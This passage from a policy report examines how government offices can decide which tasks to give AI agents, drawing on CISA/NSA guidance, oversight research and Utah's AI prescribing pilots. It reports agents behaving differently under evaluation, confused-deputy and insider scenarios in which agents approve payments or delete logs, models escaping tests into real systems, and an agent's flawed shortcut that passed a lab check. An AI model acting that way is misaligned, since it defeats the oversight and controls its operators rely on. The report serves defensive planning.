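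Irons and colleagues judged their rubric by whether the totals looked sensible. Dayos retired its old ticketing software in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in license fees, but IMDA gives no error rates for the agent or for the staff it replaced. MIT CISR, a research center at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, based its June 2026 tool for choosing AI's role on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies, and interviews can show what experienced people do but not whether it works.

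A fair test would have some offices sort their tasks with a tool and others decide as they do now, and would compare their errors, waiting times and costs a year later. A cheaper test would give raters descriptions of past projects, with the names and results removed, and check whether their answers separated the failures from the successes.

The six questions would probably have flagged Michigan's fraud findings, where the harm was high and the agency seized money long before it corrected its mistakes. This is weak evidence that the questions work, because anyone writing them today already knows about Michigan. The State Department's review of old cables is a harder test. The department can't take back a released cable, so the fifth question would have required a way to stop a harmful release in time. The surest way was to read every cable, which would have eliminated the savings. If most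 25-year-old secrets are harmless, the department's choice was reasonable and the questions would have been too strict. But that strictness would have been justified if one of the wrongly released cables named an informant who is still alive.

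## What CISA and the NSA have advised

A manager who proposes an AI agent will probably hear about advice from two security agencies, CISA and the NSA. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps defend civilian federal networks and essential services such as power and water. The NSA gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive military and intelligence systems. The security staff who authorize a grants office's systems are likely to take both agencies' recommendations seriously, although neither agency is responsible for dividing up the office's work. CISA can issue directives that civilian agencies must obey, but its advice on what to automate is voluntary.

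### Advice before AI agents

CISA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence* of November 2023, its first plan for AI, mostly concerned the agency's own work. It covered using AI responsibly, making AI systems secure, protecting critical infrastructure from malicious uses of AI, working with partners and training staff. It gave other agencies no method for choosing which tasks to automate.

In May 2025, the NSA (2025) joined Australia's cyber security center (ASD's ACSC) and other agencies in publishing more practical guidance on automated security response. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (ASD's ACSC, 2025) covers two kinds of product. A SIEM collects records of activity from an organization's computers and raises an alert when something looks unusual. A SOAR responds to these alerts by following a "playbook" that people wrote beforehand. It can isolate a computer, block network traffic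 or revoke someone's login credentials.

The agencies pointed out that attackers automate too, which is a good reason to automate some of these responses. They also warned that a badly configured SOAR can misclassify ordinary behavior as an attack and disrupt a service. In the version for executives, ASD's ACSC therefore recommended that organizations generally make their alerts accurate before automating responses to them. The same order makes sense for any task in which one system makes a judgment and another acts on it. The invented grants office, for instance, should know how often its document check is wrong before it lets software send anything based on the list.

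Accurate alerts are hard to get. If a SIEM raises too many false alarms, staff tire of them and respond late to real attacks. Staff may also come to rely on a SIEM that raises too few alerts, and miss the attacks it overlooks. A SIEM also can't raise an alert about a computer that sends it no records. ASD's ACSC gave the example of an organization that connects only 10 of its 12 servers of one type. An accuracy figure based on those 10 would not cover the other two.

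The agencies wanted security professionals, the engineers who build the automation, developers who know which services it might break, and lawyers or risk staff to help choose what to automate. They added that an expensive SOAR may sit unused if employees distrust automated responses. They did not list program managers, who often know best how an interruption would affect the public.

In December 2025, CISA, the NSA and partner agencies published principles for using AI in industrial control systems, which run equipment such as pumps and turbines. They told operators to consider whether AI suits the purpose, to keep people responsible for safety, and to make sure that the equipment can fail safely. The last principle is also useful for other systems, such as payment systems, which are safer if they stop when a result is uncertain than if they proceed anyway.

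### The May 2026 guidance on AI agents

The most direct advice on which tasks to automate is in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with CISA, the NSA and three other agencies. Its introduction says that organizations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". It also tells them never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

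Later, the agencies offer a finer method. An organization should classify an agent's actions by their potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and then choose safeguards to match. An action is usually smaller than a task. Here is how the grants office might classify the actions of an agent that answers applicants' questions, with invented error rates:

| Action | Impact if wrong | Error rate | Can the office undo it? | Safeguard |
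|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a rule | Low | 2% | Yes | A log of what the agent read |
| Sending the office's opening hours | Low | 1% | Usually | Spot checks |
| Sending an answer about a deadline | Moderate | 3% | Rarely | A person approves it first |
| Marking a question as closed | Moderate | 4% | Yes, if the applicant writes again | Any reply reopens the question |
| Deleting an applicant's message | Moderate | 0.1% | Only from a backup | The agent has no permission to delete |

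Classifying each action identifies risks that rating the whole task can miss. Answering questions sounds as if it only involves sending text, but this agent can also close a case or delete a message. The office should still make one person responsible for the whole task.

The agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions before the agent takes them, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. They also want a person to review any request to delete logs before it is carried out. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. This is sensible, because an agent that misjudges an action may also misjudge whether it needs approval.

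The agencies recommend increasing an agent's autonomy in stages. An organization starts by giving the agent limited access, keeps evaluating it, and expands its access or, after failures, reduces it. The agencies don't say how many correct cases justify the next stage. A good record at one stage is also limited evidence about the next, since moving 10,000 emails correctly doesn't show how well an agent would edit bank details. The agencies also warn that an agent may behave differently when someone is evaluating it.

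In the agencies' procurement scenario, an attacker uses a minor tool to gain an agent's power to approve payments. Other agents have also come to rely on the procurement agent's output without checking it. The attacker gets the agent to do things an ordinary user could not, which security specialists call a "confused deputy" attack.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors blame excessive access, unquestioned trust between agents and weak identity checks. Their remedies would probably have limited the damage. With them, the agent would have had only the access it needed, the system would have checked its permission before each payment, and a person would have approved changes to contracts. Approving purchases is hardly a low-risk task, but the agencies don't comment on whether an agent should have been doing it at all.

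### Why advice on low-risk tasks covers high-stakes actions

That omission is part of a wider tension in the guidance. The agencies advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk tasks, but they recommend that several agents approve a moderate-stakes action, and that a person also approve a high-stakes one.

A low-risk task can include a dangerous action. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent installs security updates on an organization's devices. A malicious insider asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its access allows it to, even though the insider has no authority over them. The agencies want controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier activities. Requiring approval before the agent deletes logs fits that aim, unlike using an agent whose whole job is to approve purchases.

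The agencies may also mean the limit as a starting point. In their conclusion, they tell organizations to "begin with" clearly defined low-risk tasks, which is weaker than "only", and to plan for unexpected behavior until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. They don't say what evidence would show that the field has matured enough.

If safeguards could make a dangerous task count as low-risk, the limit would be meaningless, because an organization could claim that any agent with enough safeguards qualified. This looser interpretation also doesn't fit the word "non-sensitive", since having a person approve each action doesn't make the data any less sensitive.

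A simpler explanation may be that advice covering only low-risk tasks would not help organizations that already use agents for riskier ones. The agencies open by noting that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defense.

CISA's own announcement adds to the confusion by leaving out the limit to low-risk tasks. CISA (2026) listed other recommendations, such as limiting agents' access, using several layers of defense and monitoring continuously. A manager who read only the announcement would come away with a much more permissive rule than one who read the introduction to the full text.

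It seems most reasonable to treat the limit as the default for a new agent and to go beyond it only with evidence from the office's own cases. This is compatible with M-25-21, which allows high-impact uses that follow its seven practices. An office that gives an agent riskier work should still write down why, because its security staff may reasonably object, citing the word "only" in the guidance.

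The advice to have several agents approve a moderate-stakes action needs more caution. Kim and colleagues found that different models often make the same mistakes. Agents built on the same model would probably share even more of them. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that by October 2026, CISA and the NSA were themselves warning AI companies not to rely solely on AI to monitor and restrain the models they test. Their warning followed a summer in which several companies' models escaped from tests and entered real organizations' systems. The same reason for an independent check applies to office agents, even though they are not frontier models in hacking tests.

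### How well the guidance sorts an office's tasks

Applied strictly, the limit would restrict the grants office more than its own sorting did, leaving it with one agent or none. Only mail routing had a low rating for both wrong and late results, and even that might not count as non-sensitive, because applicants' letters can contain bank details.

The limit covers only agents, so it doesn't apply to a language model that only lists missing documents for a specialist. But if software automatically sends a rejection based on that list, the model and the software together work much more like an agent. An office can therefore often stay within the limit by removing the system's ability to act.

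That makes the system safer against attackers, but doesn't ensure that its output is good enough to use. The ranking in the earlier hiring example excluded most of the applicants even though the model took no action in another system, so a manager can't sort tasks by the agency limit alone.

The finer method is also incomplete, because the agencies provide no scale for impact, likelihood or reversibility and no rule for combining them. Two offices could therefore put the same action in different classes. The agencies also don't say whether "likelihood" means how often the agent takes the action or how often the action goes wrong. Canada's rule is easier to apply because it names the actions that normally need a person, such as publishing or spending.

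The agencies also don't ask how well people do the task now. Suppose that staff send one payment in 400 to a thief, and that careful testing shows an agent would do so once in 4,000. The agencies' method would not count that improvement in the agent's favor. They do advise considering whether to reduce or drop low-value processes, but they give no weight to the harm of leaving a task with people who are slow or often wrong.

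The agencies wrote a security guide to help stop attackers from exploiting agents and to contain agents that misbehave. They have no special knowledge of how accurately a grants office reads budget forms. They also wrote mainly for readers other than program managers. They direct the advice on design to developers, on development to developers and vendors, and on deployment and operation to vendors and operators. An office that runs an agent is an operator, but its IT staff will get more from the pages on cryptographic keys and network segments than its program manager will.

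This reply answers the complaints about scoring and staff performance. It is less convincing on the limit to low-risk tasks, because that limit is advice about what to automate, and following it has drawbacks that the agencies didn't weigh.

Most of the guidance's value to a program manager is in setting up an agent after choosing the task. It suggests some questions for the vendor and the security staff:

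- Which actions can the agent take, and can the office switch off the ones it doesn't need?
- Does the agent have its own login, and does the system check its permissions each time it acts?
- Can the agent change or delete the logs of its own actions?
- When the agent is unsure, does it stop and ask a person?
- If an update makes the agent worse, can the office go back to the previous version?

A vendor who can't answer these questions has probably not built an agent that should handle anyone's money.

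### What CISA uses AI for

CISA's own uses of AI give some idea of how a security agency divides work in practice. CISA listed seven active uses in its inventory of December 2024:

| Use | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Removing personal information from threat reports | Flags possible names and addresses | Analysts confirm or reject each flag and remove the information |
| Scoring threat reports | Rates how reliable and complete each report is | Analysts use the score to decide what to read first |
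| Studying malicious software | Helps to explain what a sample contains | Analysts investigate it |
| Watching critical infrastructure networks | Highlights unusual activity | Analysts look for possible threats |
| Watching federal networks | Highlights unusual activity | Analysts choose which alerts to investigate |
| Summarizing publications | Drafts summaries from approved material | Staff edit and review them before publication |
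| CISAChat, an internal chatbot | Searches and summarizes CISA's files | Staff check the answer before using it |

Most of these would fall under "use AI only to assist". CISA rated none of them as affecting rights or safety, the categories that federal policy used before replacing them with "high-impact". Only three were in full operation, and the rest were at earlier stages.

Scoring threat reports comes closest to full automation. CISA sends the scores to the organizations that share threat information with it, to help their systems process the reports. It doesn't describe anyone checking each score first. A wrong score could therefore cause another organization to overlook a real threat, even though the scores are only advice.

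In the search for personal information, analysts check what the AI flags, so they will catch false alarms but not names the AI missed. CISA would have to find those through the regular audits it describes. A program manager should look for the same weakness in similar systems. The grants office's document check has it if specialists verify only the documents listed as missing.

The seven uses also exclude some commercial products that CISA mentioned but that federal rules did not require it to report as active uses. One adjusts the radio settings of its Wi-Fi network, and another applies policies against data leaks without anyone configuring them by hand. CISA thus seems willing to let AI do some routine technical work by itself, and its inventory may give the least coverage to the work it automates most fully.

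CISA's practice in 2024 was broadly as cautious as the advice it helped to write in 2026. But the inventory is more than a year older than that advice, and AI agents have improved greatly since it was compiled. It is evidence of what CISA found worth trying at the time, but it gives no error rates that would show whether people or AI did the work better.

### When waiting for a person does harm

In cyber defense, keeping a person in charge of every action has an unusually visible drawback. On November 30, 2026, CISA warned that attackers were using AI agents to automate stages of their intrusions. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports "numerous" incidents at civilian federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organizations. It calls AI agents "super intelligence" agents, using the government's new preferred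 term for AI. *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA declined to say how many federal agencies the attackers had breached.

CISA said that these tools let attackers work faster and hit more targets, but don't change their methods or the weaknesses they exploit. Much of its advice was therefore familiar, such as installing updates promptly, requiring strong proof of identity at login and giving each account as little access as possible. It also asked organizations to designate people who can take "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. Containment means cutting off an attacker's access, for example by disabling an account.

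Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, fairly described this as a call for speed. To save time, CISA advised letting a person act without asking permission first, but it did not tell agencies to let software act alone.

The FBI went further by launching Countershift, a 90-day campaign that urges organizations to respond faster and to decide who can approve actions that might interrupt critical services, according to Mboizi's *FBI Countershift Pushes for Faster Cyber Response* (2026). The FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives*, a guide from the campaign, tells organizations to identify which containment actions, such as revoking stolen credentials or isolating affected computers, can run automatically under conditions set in advance. People remain responsible for these choices, which they make before an attack.

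The FBI supported this by reporting that attackers in some intrusions went from first targeting an organization to gaining privileged access in under three hours. One security firm found that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first computer they reached. Another found that the fastest quarter of the intrusions it investigated that year reached data theft within 72 minutes. Security firms benefit from making attacks sound fast, and the 72-minute figure isn't typical. But even if a typical intruder took four times as long, one who started at midnight with nobody on duty would be stealing data before morning.

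Deciding in advance also helps people who have to act themselves. Harry Thomas, the co-founder of a security company, told Zurier (2026) in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* that whoever gets a 2 a.m. alert at a small water utility may have to work out what can be disconnected without interrupting the water supply. Louis Eichenbaum of ColorTokens, which also sells security products, praised the FBI for telling organizations to decide beforehand who has authority. The grants office can make its own list of what depends on each account before an alert comes.

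The FBI's approach seems to conflict with the May 2026 guidance, which says agents shouldn't take high-impact actions without prior human approval. The conflict is smaller if a person approves the rule the system follows rather than each action. But this is weaker than the usual human approval, because nobody reviews the particular case before the system acts. A rule approved in advance also covers only the situations people foresaw when they wrote it.

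### Suspending a flagged account

The grants office has to decide when its system should lock a flagged account immediately and when it should wait for a person. Assuming that the person who reviews the alert gets it right, the office should lock the account immediately if

*p × q × H > (1 − p) × C*

where *p* is the chance that the alert is real, *q* is how much waiting increases the chance of a theft, *H* is the harm of a theft, and *C* is the cost of locking out a colleague by mistake. Rearranging gives the lowest chance at which an immediate lock is worthwhile:

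*p > C ÷ (C + q × H)*

Here are three situations with invented figures:

| | Specialist's account at 2 a.m. | Specialist's account at 11 a.m. | Payments officer's account, an hour before payments are due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong lock | $30 | $150 | $30,000 |
| Increase in the chance of theft from waiting | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| Harm of a theft | $50,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| **Lock immediately if the chance that the alert is real is above** | **0.15%** | **6%** | **75%** |

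The case for an automatic lock is strongest at night, when a reviewer might take hours to respond and the specialist is asleep and doesn't need the account. At 11 a.m., someone can look at the alert within ten minutes, so waiting adds less risk. The payments officer's account is different because the office needs two hours to undo a wrong lock, which would make the payments late. In that hour, waiting ten minutes for a person is better unless the alert is very convincing.

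A narrower action could avoid most of that dilemma. Suppose the system blocks only changes to bank details and lets approved payments go out. If a wrong block costs $500 and a correct one still prevents the same theft, the threshold falls from 75% to about 5%. The FBI similarly recommends starting with narrow, reversible protections, because automatic actions can interrupt legitimate work.

The accuracy of the alerts matters as much as the cost of each mistake. Suppose the office gets 500 alerts a year about specialists' accounts during working hours, and ten of them are real. Locking every account immediately would cost $73,500 in wrong locks (490 × $150), while waiting for a person would cost $25,000 in expected thefts (10 × $2,500). If the office then improves its alerts so that only 40 false ones remain, and still catches all ten real ones, immediate locks would cost $6,000 and become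 cheaper than waiting, even though the locking system is the same. The 2025 advice to fix the alerts before automating the response is therefore sound.

The formula overstates the benefit of waiting for a reviewer because it leaves out the reviewer's mistakes. In the office's invented test, two people disagreed about 30% of flagged accounts, so a reviewer will sometimes dismiss a real intrusion or confirm a false alarm. The office should estimate the chance that an alert is real from past alerts it has investigated, and set separate thresholds for different kinds of alert. The FBI suggests deciding beforehand which signs justify acting immediately, such as a user reporting a login prompt they didn't start.

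A model can estimate how likely an ambiguous alert is to be real, and ordinary software, rather than an AI agent, can lock the account if the estimate passes the threshold. The model then needs no access to the accounts, so someone who manipulates it could cause a wrong lock or prevent a needed one but couldn't use it to open an account or read a file. This arrangement is closer to the playbooks that the agencies accepted in 2025 than to the agents with broad freedom to act that worried them in 2026.

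Locking an account may block new logins but leave an intruder's existing session open, so the system may also need to end open sessions and cancel other credentials. The FBI recommends testing the lock with a practice account. In the grants office, a tester could log in, have the system lock the account, check that the open session ends, and ask the person responsible for unlocking the account to restore it. The office should repeat the test at night, when it most depends on the automatic lock and the person who can reverse a mistake may be hardest to reach.

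An intruder who learns of the exception for the payments officer could wait for the hour before payments are due, when the system is least likely to lock the officer's account. The office should therefore block changes to bank details whenever an alert concerns that account, even during that hour.

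## Running the tasks that need great care

Four of the six tasks at the invented grants office fell under "automate with great care", and for all four, the office relies on a person to catch some of the system's mistakes. The federal minimum practices require human oversight of high-impact uses but don't specify how many mistakes it has to catch. An office can easily have a reviewer on every case and still miss most of the errors.

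### How well reviewers catch mistakes

Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that they share two flaws. First, they assume that people can oversee the algorithms, when the evidence suggests that people often defer to wrong outputs and overrule correct ones. Second, because of this assumption, the policies make faulty systems look safe and let agencies and vendors escape blame for the harm.

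Green also discussed a counterexample from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses a tool that scores the risk to a child when someone reports possible abuse or neglect. For a time the tool displayed some wrong scores, and staff overrode many of them. The staff had heard the caller's account, which the score didn't use, and that probably helped.

Much of the research on this subject is about tools that predict what will happen to someone, and a reviewer can't look up whether a prediction is right. The grants office's document check is easier to review, because a specialist can open the application and look for the form. Green's argument applies most strongly to tasks where the reviewer has nothing to check the output against.

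Even trained experts miss errors, though. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. The physicians first had to complete training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output, according to the trial's registration, Akhtar's *Trust or Verify?* (2025). Each physician then diagnosed six cases and could use or ignore ChatGPT's suggestions. One group got correct suggestions for all six cases, while the other got suggestions in which the researchers had inserted errors for three.

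According to the healthcare newsletter AI-Rx, the physicians with correct suggestions scored 84.9% on average and those with faulty ones scored 73.3%. The gap for their top-choice diagnosis was 18.3 percentage points.

AI-Rx attributed the drop to using AI, but both groups used it, so the trial can't show whether the physicians would have done better alone. It does give a rough idea of how much bad advice gets past a reviewer. The physicians resisted much of the bad advice, but not all of it. If the whole 11.6-point gap came from the three faulty cases, they scored about 23 points lower on those cases than they would have with good advice.

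The trial was small, and its error rate was far higher than an office would tolerate. The frequent errors may have made the physicians more alert than ordinary reviewers. A reviewer who finds a mistake in only one case in 33, rather than in every second case, has less reason to keep looking and may stop.

### Reviewing what an agent did

With an AI agent, the reviewer may also have to judge the steps that led to the output. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, drew on fieldwork in a biology lab that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged those results, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result passed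 the lab's numerical check, and the scientists found the mistake only when they retraced the agent's steps.

An agent in the grants office could make the same kind of mistake by opening three of an application's twelve attachments and guessing that the budget form is missing. When the guess is right, the list won't show that the agent left the other nine unopened.

Retracing every step the agents took would take too long. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents identified the westernmost and easternmost U.S. cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log was 7,230 words long, which takes about half an hour to read. An office that allows five minutes per case can't review its agents that way.

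Passi and Singh argue that people can oversee an agent only if they know its abilities and limits and can see what it is doing, control what it is allowed to do, and step in before a failure does serious harm. In the products they observed, developers had put more effort into pause buttons and approval prompts than into helping users understand what the agent had done. They also warn that a very reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people grow complacent.

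The detailed cases come from one lab, so they don't show how often agents fail in these ways. Scientists also have to care about method more than people in most offices do. But one case suggests a quick check. The lead researcher looked at a simple graph of how a walking fly's left and right front legs moved. The legs should alternate, so if they didn't, he knew immediately that something was wrong with the data.

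The grants office could have ordinary software label each list of missing documents with how many of the application's attachments the agent opened. A specialist who sees "3 of 12" knows to search the application, without having to read the log.

### Giving reviewers a fair chance

A specialist who sees the system's draft rejection first will tend to look for evidence that supports it. The office could instead have her read the application and record whether the charity is eligible before she opens the draft. This takes longer, so it makes most sense for decisions that could close a charity.

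She also needs the authority to disagree. Passi and Singh advise organizations to specify who can stop an agent, revoke its login or contest its output, and to give those people time and training instead of adding the work to a full schedule. Disagreeing with the system should take no more effort than agreeing with it. The design that a consulting firm proposed for Michigan's fraud system would have made disagreeing take more effort.

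Green wants agencies to go further. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all, show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works, and submit both to public review and approval. A program manager can collect the evidence even though holding a public vote on every tool isn't feasible.

The most direct way to measure how often staff catch errors is to plant some. Suppose the grants office slips 40 wrong answers into the drafts sent to staff for approval over a few months, and staff catch 28 of them, or 70%. With so few planted errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 53% to 83%, but this estimate is still much better than assuming staff catch every error.

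An agency can also use the catch rate to estimate how many real errors its staff miss. If reviewers corrected 42 real errors in the same period and caught 70% of all errors, there were probably about 60, and about 18 of them reached applicants.

Planted errors need some care:

- They should resemble mistakes that the system really makes, such as giving last year's deadline. Spelling mistakes would flatter the reviewers.
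- Software has to block any planted error that a reviewer approves, so that no applicant receives it.
- Staff should know that the office plants errors, but not which ones or when.
- The office should use the results to judge the process. If staff expect punishment for misses, they may start rejecting every draft that looks unusual.

Airport security uses a similar method, adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. Knowing about the test may keep reviewers more alert. If so, the measured catch rate will be higher than the actual rate during any period when the office stops planting errors.

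### When there are too few reviewers

Will reported that Rudolf Rojas, the Agriculture Department official who called keeping a human in the loop "untenable", would let agents run without one only if the agency had a really good framework for managing risk, had analyzed its networks and kept a protected buffer zone between them and the outside. Rojas also wanted agents to have minimal privileges and to be monitored continuously. Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at U.S. Customs and Border Protection, favored keeping humans in the loop. He compared AI to a gun given to a child and said, "you are still responsible for the consequences."

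Rojas's conditions would limit the damage if an attacker took over an agent, but they wouldn't catch wrong answers. An agent that can read only the grants office's rulebook can still give an applicant the wrong deadline. Phogat is right that the agency stays responsible, but that doesn't give it more reviewers. In remarks quoted in Hindi's *Green* (2025), Green made a similar point about existing oversight, saying that the people doing it often have many cases and a tight schedule.

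The dispute is easier to settle for one task than for the whole government. Suppose the grants office's system gives 50,000 answers a year and gets 3% of them wrong, the same rate as staff now. Approving all 50,000 at five minutes each would take about 4,167 hours, roughly the paid hours of two full-time employees.

To save staff time, an agency could have employees approve only the 8% of answers that the system flags as doubtful, and check a separate random sample equal to 5% of all answers soon after they go out. That comes to 6,500 answers and about 542 hours, or a quarter of one employee's time.

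The cheaper scheme misses most wrong answers that the system didn't flag. For example, a model working from an outdated rulebook will give last year's deadline without indicating any uncertainty. Before relying on the flags, the office should check whether flagged answers are wrong more often than unflagged ones.

The random sample is meant to reveal such faults, not to correct each wrong answer. At a 5% sampling rate, staff see on average one wrong answer for every 20 that people receive, whether the fault is common or rare. If an outdated rulebook makes every answer wrong, those 20 answers go out within hours, but if a fault affects only 80 answers a year about one small program, they take three months.

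Under a different scheme, staff choose which answers to review based on the consequences of a mistake, regardless of how confident the system is. They approve every answer about deadlines or eligible costs (a fifth of the total) and check a 5% sample of the other 40,000. This takes 1,000 hours.

The following comparison of the three schemes uses the earlier figures of $60 an hour for staff time and $600,000 a year in harm from wrong answers. It adds some invented assumptions. Reviewers catch 70% of the errors they see, and they correct sampled errors before they cause harm. The flagged answers account for 60% of the harm, and the answers about deadlines and costs account for 80%.

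| What staff check | Hours a year | Staff cost | Harm that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | $0 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Every answer | 4,167 | $250,000 | $180,000 | $430,000 |
| The 8% flagged, plus a 5% sample | 542 | $32,500 | $338,900 | $371,400 |
| Deadlines and costs, plus 5% of the rest | 1,000 | $60,000 | $259,800 | $319,800 |

Checking every answer prevents the most harm but costs the most of the three. If reviewers had to read 200 answers a day, they would probably catch fewer than 70% of errors, so checking would prevent less harm.

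The last scheme is best only if answers about deadlines and costs cause most of the harm. If they caused 40% of it, the total would be about $479,000, and the office would do better with the flags. An office could also combine the two schemes and require approval for any answer that is flagged or covers one of those topics.

So Rojas has a point about reviewing everything, at least for work like this. But the table doesn't support removing people altogether, because even the least effective scheme prevents far more harm than it costs. The answer would also differ for rejections, where there are fewer cases and each mistake can cost a charity far more.

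### Widening and withdrawing autonomy

The security agencies recommend increasing an agent's autonomy in stages but don't give numbers for when to move. The grants office might set these for answering questions:

| Stage | What happens to an answer | When the system moves up | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alongside staff | Staff write and send the answer without seeing the system's version | The system does no more harm than staff on the same questions | The office fixes the system or drops it |
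| With approval | The system drafts every answer, and staff approve it | At most 3% of drafts are wrong, and staff catch at least 70% of planted errors | More than 5% of a month's drafts are wrong |
| With sampled checks | Staff approve answers about deadlines and costs, and the system sends the rest | It stays here | Staff find ten or more wrong answers in a month's sample |

Running the system alongside staff costs the most per answer, because the office pays for the work twice, but the system's mistakes can't hurt anyone outside the office. It also allows the most reliable comparison between the system and staff, since staff who haven't seen the system's answer can't defer to it.

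Some tasks can't go through every stage. If a system had to wait for approval before suspending a compromised account at night, the delay would defeat the purpose. The office could first run the system alongside staff, then let it suspend only a few specialists' accounts, and add more accounts as the results come in.

The figure of ten wrong answers is based on what chance alone would produce. A 5% sample of 40,000 answers a year is about 167 a month. If the system still gets 3% wrong, staff who caught every error in the sample would find about five a month, though the number would vary.

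| True error rate | Wrong answers expected in the month's sample | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (no change) | 5 | 3% |
| 6% | 10 | 54% |
| 9% | 15 | 93% |

A limit of ten would send back a healthy system in about 3% of months, which gives it nearly a one-in-three chance of being sent back over a year. If the error rate doubled, the limit would miss the change in almost half of months. A lower limit would catch more real problems but raise more false alarms. The limit should also be lower if staff catch only 70% of errors, because their count will leave out the rest.

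Some failures should send the system back after a single case, such as the agent using a permission it wasn't supposed to have.

The office should write the limits down before the system goes live, because after six months of savings everyone involved will have a reason to call a bad month a fluke. The office also has to know who would do the extra work if the system crosses a limit. Going back to approving every answer would take about 350 hours a month instead of 83. If nobody has those hours, the office will either ignore its limit or leave applicants waiting.

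### What Utah's thresholds can show

Utah is testing a staged rollout with higher stakes. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system examines photos of a patient's face and prescribes creams and other topical treatments for mild to moderate acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that physicians' review loosens in three stages. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions after the system issues them up to the 500th patient, and then check only a sample. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* puts the change to sampling at about the 600th patient, because the company's chief medical adviser described the middle stage as covering roughly the next 500 patients after the first 100.

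According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. To leave that stage, the system must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops" across "hundreds of cases", which sounds stricter than a count of 100 patients. A hard stop is a patient whom the system must refuse or pass to a person, such as someone who is pregnant or under 18. In the last stage, physicians audit at least 10% of prescriptions each month and review every reported adverse event.

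A perfect record on 100 patients would show little about rare mistakes. By the rule of thumb for tests without errors, the system could still make a serious mistake in up to about 3% of cases. After 500 patients without a serious mistake, that upper limit would fall to 0.6%, or one in 167. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 patients in a row without a serious mistake.

The 95% threshold is also an imprecise test with a sample of 100 prescriptions. If physicians agreed with 95 of them, the true rate of agreement could be from about 89% to 98%. A system with a true rate of 93% would have a 29% chance of passing.

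How well the first 100 patients test the hard stops depends on how many of them should trigger one. If five should and the system catches all five, it could still be missing up to 45% of such patients. Some hard stops are simple to test without patients because ordinary software can apply them, for example by checking a date of birth. Others depend on the AI's judgment, such as whether a photo shows acne that is too severe. The company's adviser told KSL that it had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If enough of those cases involved hard stops, they are better evidence of whether the hard stops work than the first 100 patients are.

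Agreement is also an imperfect measure because automation bias will push it up if physicians see the system's recommendation before they form their own view. Careless review therefore makes the threshold easier to pass. In an older Utah pilot, a system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that the clinicians reviewing it agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is encouraging if they judged the cases separately, but two physicians who both defer to the AI will also agree with each other. Planting some wrong recommendations would help show whether reviewers are deferring to the AI.

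The Doctronic pilot also shows how a threshold can cover too many kinds of case. It began with larger numbers than Nolla's. Physicians were to review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. But the system handles 192 drugs, and physicians would learn little about how it handles antidepressants from 250 renewals that were mostly for common blood pressure pills. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since changed the rule so that each group of drugs needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can advance.

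The grants office should do the same. If it counts all answers together, the system's good record on easy questions about opening hours could lead the office to let it answer questions about eligible costs.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked for the Doctronic pilot to be suspended immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a physician still reviewed every renewal. That review makes the early stage safer than the later ones, but how much safer depends on how many errors the physicians catch. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), Eric Bressman called the state's approach a "flawed regulatory playbook".

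The numbers seem defensible for acne creams because most mistakes would do mild harm that a patient would notice and could stop, and the system is not allowed to prescribe the riskier pills. The same 100 patients would be far too few for a drug where one mistake in 50 could kill someone. Utah's office says it is less willing to test a use if a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

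The rules for stopping may be the more useful part for a program manager to copy. If the system misses a benchmark, it doesn't advance. A severe adverse event must be reported to regulators within 24 hours and returns every prescription to physicians' review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm. The office's *Regulatory Relief Process* calls for companies to publish a pilot's current phase and when it changed, so outsiders can see whether the state kept to its limits.

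### Appeals and requests for a person

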